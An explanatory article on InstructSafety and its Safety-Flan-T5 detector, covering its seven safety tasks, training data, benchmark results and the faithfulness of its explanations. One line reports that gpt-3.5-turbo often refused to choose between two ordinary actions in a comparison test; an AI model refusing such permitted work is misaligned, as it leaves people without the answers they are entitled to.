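# InstructSafety, an instruction-tuned text safety detector that labels and explains

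## What InstructSafety is and how it was trained

InstructSafety is a framework for training a language model to detect unsafe text, such as insults, threats, prejudice, lewdness and immoral advice. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *InstructSafety*, along with a finished detector, Safety-Flan-T5. The five authors, all from the Conversational AI group (CoAI) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published the paper in December 2023 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

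Depending on the instruction, Safety-Flan-T5 can label a comment or conversation as safe or unsafe, or return the kind of problem, the group of people under attack, the offending words, or a one-sentence explanation. It comes in three sizes, with 780 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Zhang and colleagues announced that they would release the processed data, the model and the code. Salesforce distributes a separate model with a similar name, safety-flan-t5-base.

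### Safety detection and its faults in 2023

Safety detection means deciding automatically whether a text could do harm. Online forums need it to screen comments, and companies that run chatbots to screen conversations. InstructSafety deals only with the text itself, whether a person or a model wrote it.

A detector can go wrong by raising a false alarm, which flags a harmless text as unsafe, or by a miss, which passes an unsafe text as safe. Suppose that 20 of 100 comments are unsafe and that a detector flags 16, of which 12 deserve it. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 12 out of 16, or 75%. Recall, the share of unsafe texts that the detector catches, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

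F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 67% in this example. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 88%, but a detector that never flagged anything would still reach 80%, so researchers often prefer F1 when most texts are harmless.

Zhang and colleagues built InstructSafety to fix four faults in the detectors of the time. Labels were coarse, with some detectors only sorting text into safe and unsafe and others covering a narrow range of problems, such as those around hate speech. Most detectors gave a numerical score without explaining it. Many could not handle multi-turn conversations, where a reply such as "Sure, go ahead" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what came before it. Most were also trained on data from only a few sources, which made them unreliable on text from elsewhere.

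*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides good outside evidence for the last complaint. It uses 3,728 short sentences to test 29 separate abilities of a hate-speech detector. Eighteen of the tests use different forms of hate, and the other eleven use harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants". The four detectors tested, two of them commercial, reacted too strongly to particular keywords and often flagged people who were quoting hate to condemn it. A detector can do well on examples held back from its own dataset by learning a crude rule, such as treating any mention of a minority group as hate, that fails on new text.

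Guard models, which are language models that screen another model's prompts and responses, often still give no reasons for their decisions. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, tests 18 guard models, and only three generate explanations.

### Seven tasks in one form

InstructSafety uses a model that writes text, so its output can be a label, a phrase or a whole sentence. Many earlier detectors, built on models such as BERT, were classifiers that could only choose from a fixed set of labels. InstructSafety was trained by instruction tuning, in which a model learns from many tasks, each stated as a written instruction with its correct output. This is meant to teach it to follow instructions in general, including some that were not in its training.

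Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested instruction tuning at Google on a model with 137 billion parameters. They took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten instruction templates for each. When they trained on the same tasks without the instructions, the model did substantially worse on new kinds of task, so practice on many tasks did not explain all of the gain. Guard models have since adopted the same approach. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on Polish-language safety classifiers, describes generative guard models such as Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian as treating safety as an instruction-following task.

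Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to seven tasks and give them all a single form:

Instruction + Text ⇒ Output

The table below applies six of the tasks to one mild, invented sentence: "Old people are hopeless with computers, so keep Grandad away from the laptop." The comparison task needs options, so the two invented actions for it are (A) showing a neighbour how her new phone works and (B) laughing at a neighbour who cannot work her phone. The answers are illustrative and follow the format of the training data, but Safety-Flan-T5 did not produce them.

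| Task | What the model has to do | Answer in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Safety judgement | Judge the text as a whole; here, whether it is safe and fair | No |
| Problem detection | List all the kinds of problem in the text | Stereotypes, discrimination or biased opinions |
| Problem judgement | Decide whether the text shows one named problem; here, lewdness | No |
| Safety comparison | Choose between two or more options; here, the safer and fairer one | (A) |
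| Target detection | Name the group of people whom the text may attack | Elderly people |
| Span detection | Copy out the words that cause the problem | hopeless with computers |
| Safety explanation | Give the reason in ordinary language | It is wrong to assume that people cannot learn a skill because of their age. |

In problem detection, the user may append a list of possible problems to the instruction. Without a list, the model chooses from six defaults that the authors drew from their datasets: bias, lewdness, aggression, insult, sensitive topics, and immorality or illegality. In problem judgement, the user fills in a blank in the instruction with the name of any problem, including one that no training dataset covers.

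For a harmless text, the correct output for problem detection, target detection, span detection and safety explanation is "None". Dialogues use nearly the same instructions, but these refer to the response instead of the text, and the input includes the earlier turns as context.

Safety-Flan-T5 answers one instruction at a time, so a moderator who wants a verdict, a target and a reason has to run the same comment through the model three times. The method does not ensure that the three answers agree. The model could judge a comment unsafe and then return "None" under the explanation instruction. The CoAI group changed this in its next detector, *ShieldLM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which was trained to always give an answer followed by an analysis.

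### The training data

Zhang and colleagues surveyed public datasets on safety and kept only those labelled by people rather than automatic models, which left 39. The sources range from Twitter, Reddit and news-site comments to chatbot dialogues and collections of everyday moral judgements. Most datasets serve more than one task. SBIC, a collection of social media posts with notes on their biased implications, supplies examples for five of the seven tasks.

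The datasets differ greatly in size, and the largest would dominate training without a limit, so InstructSafety's training data was capped at a fixed number of samples for each dataset-task pair. The idea came from *InstructDial* (Gupta, Jiao and colleagues, 2022), which instruction-tuned models on 48 dialogue tasks with a cap of 5,000 samples per task. InstructSafety's caps are higher, and highest for the tasks with the least data.

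| Task | Datasets | Cap per dataset | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety judgement | 32 | 10,000 | 305,980 |
| Problem detection | 28 | 11,000 | 179,431 |
| Problem judgement | 13 | 12,000 | 112,720 |
| Safety comparison | 8 | 18,000 | 77,208 |
| Target detection | 9 | 15,000 | 75,629 |
| Span detection | 3 | 30,000 | 17,210 |
| Safety explanation | 5 | 20,000 | 76,504 |
| Total | 39 different datasets | | 844,682 |

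The caps only partly balance the tasks. Safety judgement still supplies 36% of all samples, compared with 9% for explanation and 2% for span detection, the two tasks that bear most directly on the detector's claim to be explainable. A higher cap could not have helped span detection much, because few people have marked up offensive passages word by word, and the three span datasets together fall far short of the 90,000 samples the cap allows.

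To reduce false alarms, the authors supplemented the public data with about 3,400 machine-written harmless sentences that mention identity groups. They acknowledge that the datasets may still contain labelling errors and bias, and may have too few examples of some dangers, such as leaks of private information.

Every task has several hand-written instructions, and each sample is given one of them at random. Safety judgement has ten, problem detection and span detection have six each, and safety comparison has three. One of the ten for safety judgement is "Is the following text safe, fair, ethical and reasonable?" The other nine reverse the question, for example by checking for harm or prejudice. The right answer for the same insulting comment is therefore "no" under one instruction and "yes" under another, so the model needs both the instruction and the comment to answer correctly.

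That matters because instruction-tuned models may ignore their instructions and still score well, as Gupta and colleagues warn. Their remedies included extra exercises in which the model had to match an instruction to an input and its output. InstructSafety has no such exercises and relies on varied tasks and wordings.

### From Flan-T5 to Safety-Flan-T5

Training started from Flan-T5, Google's instruction-tuned version of the older model T5. Both models have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output piece by piece. Google had already tuned Flan-T5 on 1,836 tasks (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023, *The Flan Collection*). Zhang and colleagues observe that few of the tasks used to tune models of this kind concern safety, and they attribute the models' weakness as safety detectors to this. A second round of instruction tuning, on safety alone, produced Safety-Flan-T5.

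Wei and colleagues had given some reason to doubt that instruction tuning would suit models this small. They found that it made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new kinds of task, perhaps because the training tasks used up all the models' capacity. But Longpre and colleagues found that T5's performance on tasks outside the training collection kept rising as they added more training tasks, at every size except the smallest, which is about a tenth as big as the smallest Safety-Flan-T5.

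In training, the encoder receives the instruction and the text, and the decoder has to produce the correct output. The measure of error is the standard cross-entropy loss. For a correct output made up of the pieces y₁, y₂, … (words or parts of words), it is

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | instruction, text, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each correct piece, in view of the input and the pieces before it. The loss is zero if the model is certain of every correct piece, and it grows as the probabilities fall. Training adjusts the parameters to lower it. A one-word verdict and a full sentence of explanation go through exactly the same procedure, which is what allows the authors to mix samples from all seven tasks together. It also means that the model learns to reproduce the wording of its reference explanations. The loss contains no test of whether an explanation is the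 real ground for a verdict.

Training used batches of 128 samples and ran for at most 50,000 steps, or about seven and a half passes through the data. The final model is the version with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. Training ran on four Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each and took about 24 hours for the 11-billion-parameter model. The model always generates the most probable next token, so the same input gives the same answer.

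### What "zero-shot" and "full-shot" mean here

Zhang and colleagues divide their tests into zero-shot and full-shot. A full-shot test uses a dataset whose training split they used to train Safety-Flan-T5, though often only in part because of the caps. A zero-shot test uses a dataset or task they left out of training.

The InstructSafety paper uses "zero-shot" for two kinds of test. HateCheck was not used in training at all. DiaSafety, a dataset of unsafe chatbot replies, was used in training for other tasks but not for problem judgement, and the paper puts "zero-shot" in quotation marks when it describes that test.

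Wei and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a dataset counts as unseen only if training included no dataset of the same task type. HateCheck would not count as unseen under this standard, since Safety-Flan-T5 was trained to judge safety on 32 datasets, many of them about hate speech. A good zero-shot score on HateCheck is evidence that the detector works on new sentences, but much weaker evidence that it would work on a new kind of task.

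### Which choices made a difference

The authors checked their main design choices with ablations, experiments that repeat the training with one ingredient changed.

To test the effect of the number of datasets, they trained on random selections of 10, 20 and 30 of the 39 datasets and measured accuracy on HateCheck. Overall, accuracy rose with the number of datasets, which fits what Wei and colleagues saw when they added groups of tasks to their own training mixture. But the caps apply to each dataset separately, so a model trained on fewer datasets probably also had fewer samples, and the experiment does not separate the benefit of variety from that of volume.

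The choice of base model mattered most at small sizes. After identical safety training, the 770-million-parameter Flan-T5 (listed elsewhere in the paper as 780 million) averaged 72.3 over the seven tasks, 2.6 points higher than plain T5 at 69.7. The gain was 2.1 points at 3 billion parameters and 0.3 at 11 billion.

More than half of the gain at the smallest size comes from one task, problem judgement, where Flan-T5 scored 78.6 and T5 scored 68.5. At 11 billion parameters, the two tied on that task at 83.0. The test uses problems from DiaSafety that the model never had to judge one by one in training, and the instruction gives a short definition of each, so a model that already knows how to follow instructions has an advantage. A large enough T5 seems to learn this skill from the safety data alone.

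The average warrants some caution because it combines accuracy, F1 and a measure of word overlap with reference answers. Across training runs of Safety-Flan-T5 with three random seeds, the averages varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. The gains at the two smaller model sizes are well above this variation, but the gain at 11 billion parameters is only just above it.

Flan-T5 also did better than newer models with a different design. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 71.1 after the same safety training, and Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, averaged 72.1. The smallest Flan-T5 scored slightly higher than both with about one-seventeenth of the parameters. The largest Flan-T5 averaged only 2.2 points more than the smallest, so someone who has to screen many comments cheaply loses fairly little, on average, by choosing the small model.

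The last ablation tested whether training on many datasets at once reduces accuracy. InstructSafety compared Safety-Flan-T5, trained on all 39 datasets, with copies of the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 that were each tuned on one test dataset. Safety-Flan-T5 broadly kept up with these specialists on each task, so one model can replace them with little loss of accuracy, at least at that size. The paper does not report the same comparison for the smaller models, where there is more reason to expect a loss. Longpre and colleagues found that performance on familiar tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, more so in smaller models.

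## Judging whether a text is unsafe, and in what way

### False alarms about groups of people

An early version of Safety-Flan-T5 labeled the sentence "His teacher is a woman" as unsafe, and it tended to do the same with other sentences that mentioned certain groups. Zhang and colleagues suspected the training data, in which many of the sentences about such groups are labeled unsafe. One of the 39 datasets, from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), has about 40,000 entries, and 54% of them are hateful, a much higher share than in comparable datasets. A model can easily learn from such data to treat any mention of a group as hate.

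InstructSafety corrected the fault with extra training data, starting from a list of 24 groups that may face discrimination, among them women, gay people, refugees and immigrants, poor people, Muslims and people with mental health conditions. Two OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003, wrote descriptions mentioning each group, of the kind that might come up in a conversation. They also wrote sentences on fixed patterns, such as "Her colleague is …" or "The singer is …", with the group in the gap. All of these sentences were run through the 3-billion-parameter Safety-Flan-T5, and the ones it wrongly flagged were added to the training data for safety judgement. This added 3,363 sentences, of which 3,153 were free descriptions and 210 followed the patterns. In a check of 100 chosen at random, 99 really were harmless.

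The additions are only about 1% of the safety judgement samples. But the model had got them all wrong, so it probably learned more from them than it would have from the same number of random harmless sentences.

Zhang and colleagues call these sentences "adversarial samples", a term that usually means inputs crafted to fool a model, such as a threat respelled to slip past a filter. The sentences here are harmless, and they do not prepare the detector for users who try to evade it. HateCheck includes some hate with altered spelling, but Zhang and colleagues give no separate score for it, and they did not search for wordings that would get past their own detector.

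### The HateCheck results

The table shows the percentage of HateCheck's sentences that each system judged correctly.

| System | All | Hateful | Non-hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Flan-T5, 11 billion | 96.3 | 98.6 | 91.1 |
| Safety-Flan-T5, 3 billion | 95.5 | 98.4 | 89.1 |
| Safety-Flan-T5, 780 million | 93.4 | 97.6 | 84.3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 90.0 | 99.8 | 68.4 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 80.9 | 99.1 | 40.9 |
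| Perspective API | 76.6 | 89.5 | 48.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 76.1 | 100.0 | 23.6 |

Safety-Flan-T5 outperformed the other language models only because it classified the non-hateful sentences more accurately. Both GPT-3.5 models detected slightly more of the hateful sentences, but text-davinci-003 also flagged 76% of the non-hateful ones, even though it had helped write the harmless sentences for the correction.

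The comparison somewhat favors Safety-Flan-T5. InstructSafety takes Perspective API's figures from Röttger and colleagues' original 2021 HateCheck paper, and the service may have changed since then. It prompts the GPT-3.5 models and plain Flan-T5 with only a simple question about whether the text is safe, and acknowledges that better prompts might have raised the GPT-3.5 scores.

Even 91.1% can mean a lot of false alarms. Suppose that a forum receives 1,000 posts, of which 50 are hateful, and that the largest Safety-Flan-T5 does as well on them as on HateCheck. It catches 98.6% of the 50 hateful posts, or about 49. It also flags 8.9% of the 950 others, or about 85. The share of flags that are right is

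49 ÷ (49 + 85) = 37%

With Perspective API's figures, the forum would get about 45 correct flags and 492 false alarms, so 8% of the flags would be right. A real forum should see fewer false alarms from either system, because most ordinary comments resemble hate much less than HateCheck's non-hateful sentences do.

HateCheck's labels also concern hate, whereas the prompts concern safety. Röttger and colleagues count abuse as hate only if it targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one. They therefore label insults to individuals or professions "non-hateful", and these make up roughly a tenth of the non-hateful sentences. A good safety detector ought to flag such insults, but doing so counts as an error here. They could account for most of the false alarms from the largest Safety-Flan-T5, but no more than about a third of those from gpt-3.5-turbo. Zhang and colleagues do not break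 their scores down by type of sentence, so the real rate of false alarms could be well below 8.9%.

The training data may have helped too. Vidgen's dataset includes about 15,000 altered entries designed to be difficult, and Vidgen and colleagues found that models trained on its later rounds did better on HateCheck. Two of the dataset's four authors also worked on HateCheck. Safety-Flan-T5 was trained on material made with aims similar to HateCheck's, though not on HateCheck's own sentences.

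### How much the correction helped

To measure the effect of the 3,363 sentences, the authors also trained each model without them. Including the sentences raised accuracy on non-hateful sentences by 3.3 points for the 780-million-parameter model, 3.9 points for the 3-billion model and 0.2 points for the 11-billion model. The authors suggest that the largest model had little to gain because it scored 90.9% without them. The selection of sentences may also have mattered, since all of them were ones that the 3-billion model, which gained the most, had gotten wrong.

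The correction lowered the largest model's overall accuracy on this test from 96.5% to 96.3%. It removed about two false alarms but added about ten misses. The drop is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

HateCheck is also a favourable test of this correction, because all seven groups it covers are on the authors' list of 24. The results do not show whether the detector became fairer to groups missing from that list, such as Latinos and Native Americans.

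OpenAI's experience suggests that such corrections may not carry over well to real text. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) audited five moderation services, including one that OpenAI had trained on similar template sentences. For each of nine identity groups, they divided the false-alarm rate on texts about the group by the rate on all texts, so a ratio above 1 means that texts about the group are wrongly flagged more often than average. The training had largely solved the problem on template sentences for seven groups, whose ratios were at or near zero, but the ratio was 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for terms for straight people. The problem remained on ordinary comments and posts, where texts about non-Christian religions had a ratio of 2.19.

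### Problems that depend on the conversation

Zhang and colleagues tested problem judgement, the yes-or-no question about one named problem, on DiaSafety. This dataset has about 11,000 exchanges, each with a message and a reply. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected them from Reddit, existing datasets and chatbots. Four of InstructSafety's five authors were part of that team.

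The unsafe replies in DiaSafety look harmless when read alone. "I agree, I would like to see this happen" is unsafe only because the previous speaker applauded someone for using violence. The model was given a short definition of each of five problems and asked whether the reply showed it. The table gives the model's F1 scores alongside those of RoBERTa, an older type of classifier that Sun and colleagues had trained on DiaSafety.

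| Problem | RoBERTa | gpt-3.5-turbo | Safety-Flan-T5, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offending the user | 85.2 | 66.7 | 80.0 |
| Ignoring a risk to the user's health | 77.2 | 62.9 | 80.6 |
| Giving unqualified medical advice | 94.5 | 36.7 | 94.4 |
| Agreeing with toxic content | 94.5 | 26.0 | 93.1 |
| Expressing a biased opinion | 66.0 | 49.7 | 66.7 |
| Average | 83.5 | 48.4 | 83.0 |

Zhang and colleagues treat the near tie with RoBERTa as evidence that their detector can judge problems that were not in its training data. This claim is too strong, because they had already trained it on DiaSafety for other tasks, including problem detection, in which the model lists all the problems in a text. The two systems also did different tasks. RoBERTa had to choose between "safe" and five kinds of problem, while Safety-Flan-T5 checked for one problem at a time.

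The labels also have weaknesses. For three of the problems, three crowd workers voted on each reply, and they often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.24 for ignoring a risk to 0.50 for offending the user, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For medical advice and agreement with toxic content, Sun and colleagues used classifiers to assign the labels, and a human check of 200 samples put their accuracy at 92% and 93%. These labels are an exception to InstructSafety's rule of using only data labelled by people. Safety-Flan-T5 scores highest on these two problems, and some of its success there may come from learning to imitate the classifiers that assigned the labels.

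Medical advice is also a poor test of whether a detector understands context. When Sun and colleagues hid the first message from their classifier, its F1 fell by 22.2 points for replies that offend the user but by only 3.6 for medical advice, because the classifier could recognize medical advice from the medical words in the reply.

Still, the ability to use context is an advantage. Sun and colleagues also tested Perspective API on the simpler question of whether a reply was safe. It scored 40.8 when given only the reply and 58.3 when given the message as well, compared with 50.8 for random guessing.

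### Listing problems and comparing actions

InstructSafety tested problem detection on the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification dataset, using five labels: toxic, obscene, identity hate, insult and threat. The largest Safety-Flan-T5 reached an accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 63.6% for Perspective API and 51.9% for gpt-3.5-turbo given two worked examples. The smallest Safety-Flan-T5 reached 72.1%, so size made almost no difference. Safety-Flan-T5 and Perspective API both had the advantage of being trained on this dataset.

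The test set has a far higher share of unsafe comments than the original data. To save costs, InstructSafety draws a random sample of 20,000 comments, about 90% of them safe, and then removes 15,000 of the safe ones to balance the set. About 60% of the remaining 5,000 are safe. Removing so many safe comments makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in use. For example, a detector that catches 90% of unsafe comments and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would make 1,800 correct flags and 1,800 false alarms on the full sample, so half of its flags would be right. On the reduced set, it would make the same 1,800 correct flags but only 300 false alarms, so 86% of its flags would be right.

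F1 is a better measure than accuracy because a detector that never found a problem would still be about 60% accurate on the reduced set. Averaged over the five labels, F1 was 73.8 for the largest Safety-Flan-T5 and 66.5 for Perspective API.

Perspective API returns scores, so its result depends on the threshold for flagging a text, which the InstructSafety paper does not state. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective's F1 drops quite steeply on either side of the best threshold, so a different threshold might have narrowed the gap.

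For safety comparison, InstructSafety uses pairs of actions from *Scruples*, a dataset that Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) drew from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers paired the actions at random, and five crowd workers judged which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

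The largest Safety-Flan-T5 scored 0.763 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 for the two possible answers. RoBERTa, trained on the same dataset, scored 0.746, and text-davinci-003, which was not trained on it, scored 0.631. InstructSafety leaves out gpt-3.5-turbo because that model often refused to choose.

The lead over RoBERTa is small but larger than the variation between training runs. Its connection to safety is less clear, because many of the pairs concern manners more than harm. Lourie and colleagues stress that people are often divided over such cases. Zhang and colleagues warn that their model's ethical judgements reflect the values of the people who labelled the data, which other groups may not share.

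### Veiled threats and reclaimed slurs

The InstructSafety paper also shows how four systems judged four example sentences. One is a veiled threat that contains no offensive words: "Your secrets aren't so safe, if you know what I mean". The largest Safety-Flan-T5 and Perspective API labeled it safe, while both GPT-3.5 models flagged it. The paper attributes the miss to limited training data and model capacity.

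In another example, a gay speaker proudly uses an anti-gay slur for himself and objects to being banned for it. Of the four systems, only Safety-Flan-T5 labeled the text safe. This is encouraging, but it is a single hand-picked sentence. HateCheck has a group of sentences with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use with pride or affection, and a separate score for these sentences would have been better evidence.

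More recent detectors still have trouble with identity terms. Becker and colleagues tested nine hate-speech detectors, and eight did badly on texts about gay people. Perspective API correctly flagged 87 of these texts and wrongly flagged 508. One harmless text that the detectors flagged began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight". The problem did not appear when the researchers reran the analysis on the original study's results, so they attribute it to the thresholds they chose. If they are right, a threshold that works well overall can fail badly for one group. Safety-Flan-T5 answers in words, so it avoids this threshold problem, but moderators have no simple threshold to adjust if it flags too much.

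Sensitive words explain only some false alarms. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4o harmless comments from three datasets and found that about half of those it wrongly flagged contained no offensive term. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the comment "Yes you are." toxic. When models were asked to imagine who might have written a harmless comment and in what situation, their answers leaned more towards politics, debate and conspiracy theories for comments they had wrongly flagged than for those they had correctly passed. Larger models generally raised fewer false alarms, but GPT-4 Turbo showed stronger associations of this kind than two weaker models. Adding harmless sentences about identity groups, as InstructSafety did, would not obviously help with these errors.

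Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because the same words may be friendly or hateful depending on who uses them. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, assuming that its author also belonged to the community, which a moderation system often cannot determine.

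Agreement between the models and the community members ranged from slightly below chance to 0.30 on the same kind of scale as before. It was lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities. WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. It was designed for requests to chatbots, so social media posts are not a fair test of it, but a platform that used it to screen comments would risk flagging reclaimed slurs as harmful.

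Chance and Chang also tried adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. This improved results for four models and worsened them for two, while the other two did not accept such instructions. The F1 of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mainly because it flagged fewer posts overall, including fewer derogatory ones.

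## Explaining a verdict with targets, passages and reasons

Zhang and colleagues call Safety-Flan-T5 explainable because, along with a verdict, it can output the group under attack, the offending words and a reason in ordinary language. They compared each output with answers from human annotators, using datasets that had also supplied training data.

### The group attacked

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel et al., 2019) introduced SBIC, for which crowd workers annotated about 45,000 social media posts. If a post seemed to target a group, the workers picked the group from a list or wrote in another, naming 1,414 different groups in total. They agreed on the exact group 80.2% of the time. Safety-Flan-T5 learns to reproduce the group names the workers gave.

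The test uses BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. BLEU-2 compares single words and pairs of neighbouring words, while BLEU-4 compares sequences of up to four words. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps. Scores here run from 0 to 100.

The largest Safety-Flan-T5 scored 80.3 on BLEU-2 and 78.1 on ROUGE-L, compared with 77.0 and 71.3 for a GPT-2 model that Sap and colleagues had trained on SBIC. The smallest Safety-Flan-T5 scored 76.7 on BLEU-2, slightly below GPT-2. GPT-2's task was harder, since it had to produce a full description of each post, including whether it was lewd and what stereotype it implied.

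These measures give low scores to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference label. SBIC often uses labels such as "muslim folks", and the answer "Muslims" shares no word with that label. Zhang and colleagues therefore left the GPT-3.5 models out of this test, so the results do not show whether Safety-Flan-T5 identifies targets better than a general chatbot.

### The words at fault

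Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, had crowd workers label about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab as hateful, offensive or normal. For hateful and offensive posts, two or three workers also highlighted the words, usually five or six, that justified the label. Safety-Flan-T5 learns to copy these highlighted words.

Token F1 compares the two sets of marked words. Suppose that annotators highlight "Teenagers are lazy" in the sentence "Teenagers are lazy and never help out", and that a detector marks all seven words. Precision is 3 out of 7, or 43%, and recall is 3 out of 3, or 100%:

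token F1 = 2 × 0.43 × 1.00 ÷ (0.43 + 1.00) = 0.60

Overlap F1 is stricter because it counts a match only if the words that two passages share make up more than half of the words that appear in either. Here they share 3 of 7 words, so the detector gets no credit.

| System | Token F1 | Overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Flan-T5, 11 billion | 0.707 | 0.563 |
| Safety-Flan-T5, 780 million | 0.703 | 0.553 |
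| text-davinci-003 | 0.565 | 0.363 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.517 | 0.335 |
| BiRNN | 0.506 | 0.222 |
| BERT | 0.497 | 0.130 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 0.447 | 0.221 |

The posts average about 23 words, so a detector that marked every word would reach a token F1 of roughly 0.38. Plain Flan-T5 scores only a little higher, while Safety-Flan-T5 scores much higher.

But the other systems had less preparation or a different purpose. The GPT-3.5 models and plain Flan-T5 were given only two worked examples, whereas Safety-Flan-T5 was trained on HateXplain's highlights. BiRNN and BERT are classifiers that do not write out passages, so Mathew and colleagues inferred the classifiers' highlights from attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the model's internal summary of a text. Words with high weights can be scattered across a post, which may explain the low overlap scores.

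HateXplain's labels are also imperfect. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a new model disagreed with the label, and found problems with 335 of them. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group. A detector trained on such errors could learn to return "None" when a post contains an insult it should mark.

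### A reason in a sentence

The reasons come from *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of about 58,000 conversations. GPT-3 wrote the lines of a speaker with bad ideas, and crowd workers wrote constructive replies. The workers based each reply on one or two "rules of thumb", such as "It is wrong to call 911 just for fun." They could write their own rules or choose from candidates, some of them generated by a language model. Safety-Flan-T5 learns to produce these rules, which count as explanations in the test.

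A rule of thumb states a norm, but it may not identify what in the conversation breaks it. ProsocialDialog also contains workers' written justifications for their safety labels, such as "Speaker doesn't have a good reason for borrowing the car and disappearing." These justifications are closer to an explanation of a verdict, but InstructSafety's test uses the rules of thumb.

The largest Safety-Flan-T5 scored 15.34 on BLEU-4, compared with 16.52 for Canary, a specialist model that Kim and colleagues trained to write a safety label and a rule together. On F1 for shared words, the scores were 41.83 and 43.28. Zhang and colleagues suggest their model scored lower because it used only about 20% of the training data. They did not test this, and Canary's earlier training on moral judgements may also have helped. Plain T5, trained on the same conversations but not on moral judgements first, reached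 an F1 of only 38.91.

Shared wording is poor evidence that a reason is sound. If the reference is "It is wrong to laugh at old people", the answer "It is fine to laugh at old people" matches seven of its eight words but means the opposite. "Treat the elderly with respect" makes a similar point to the reference but shares no words with it. Sap and colleagues warn that small differences in word-overlap scores sometimes track human judgement only weakly. They read a selection of their own model's outputs and found that it often produced generic stereotypes about a group instead of what the post implied.

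Zhang and colleagues again left out the GPT-3.5 models because the scores might greatly underestimate them. The test shows that Safety-Flan-T5 can imitate the dataset's rules almost as closely as a specialist. It doesn't show that the model's reasons are good, because the paper reports no human ratings of them.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision.

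For example, a detector might flag "Old people are hopeless with computers" only because it contains the words "old people". If it then explained that age does not stop anyone from learning, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. A moderator who read it would have no reason to suspect that the detector would also flag "Old people live next door".

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that training a system on human-written explanations does not guarantee that its own explanations are faithful. They also argue that human answers cannot test faithfulness, because people can judge which parts of a text should have affected a model's output but don't know which parts did. All three of InstructSafety's tests compare outputs with human answers, so they measure plausibility at best.

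Safety-Flan-T5 gives its verdict and its reason in response to separate queries, so the written reason cannot have caused the verdict, although both may depend on the same features inside the network. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the two contradict each other. Generating both in one output would not rule out contradictions either. GPT-2 generated its description of each SBIC post in a single output, but it sometimes marked a post as inoffensive and named a group that the post offended.

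There are ways to test the faithfulness of highlighted words. Mathew and colleagues used two measures, where p is the probability that the model gives to its original verdict:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

If the verdict depended on the highlighted words, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency close to zero. Their most accurate model, a BERT trained on the human highlights, had the worst sufficiency score, 0.160, when they took its highlights from attention weights. Researchers could run the same test on Safety-Flan-T5 by comparing its probabilities for "yes" and "no" before and after deleting the passages it marks. One such test would not be conclusive, because tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with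 Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

### Whether explanations help a reviewer

Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the model's outputs by hand in important cases, and believe its explanations can help reviewers judge correctly. That could be true even if the explanations are unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, but they would learn nothing about its reasoning from the highlights.

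The InstructSafety paper includes no trial with reviewers to test its authors' belief. In such a trial, researchers would show some reviewers only the verdict and others the target, passage and reason as well, then compare the two groups' speed and accuracy.

Research on other systems gives mixed evidence that explanations help. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on professional social media moderators. Structured explanations cut decision time by 7.4%, while generic ones had no effect on speed and moderators often ignored them. Moderators might also ignore a broad rule of thumb and work no faster with it.

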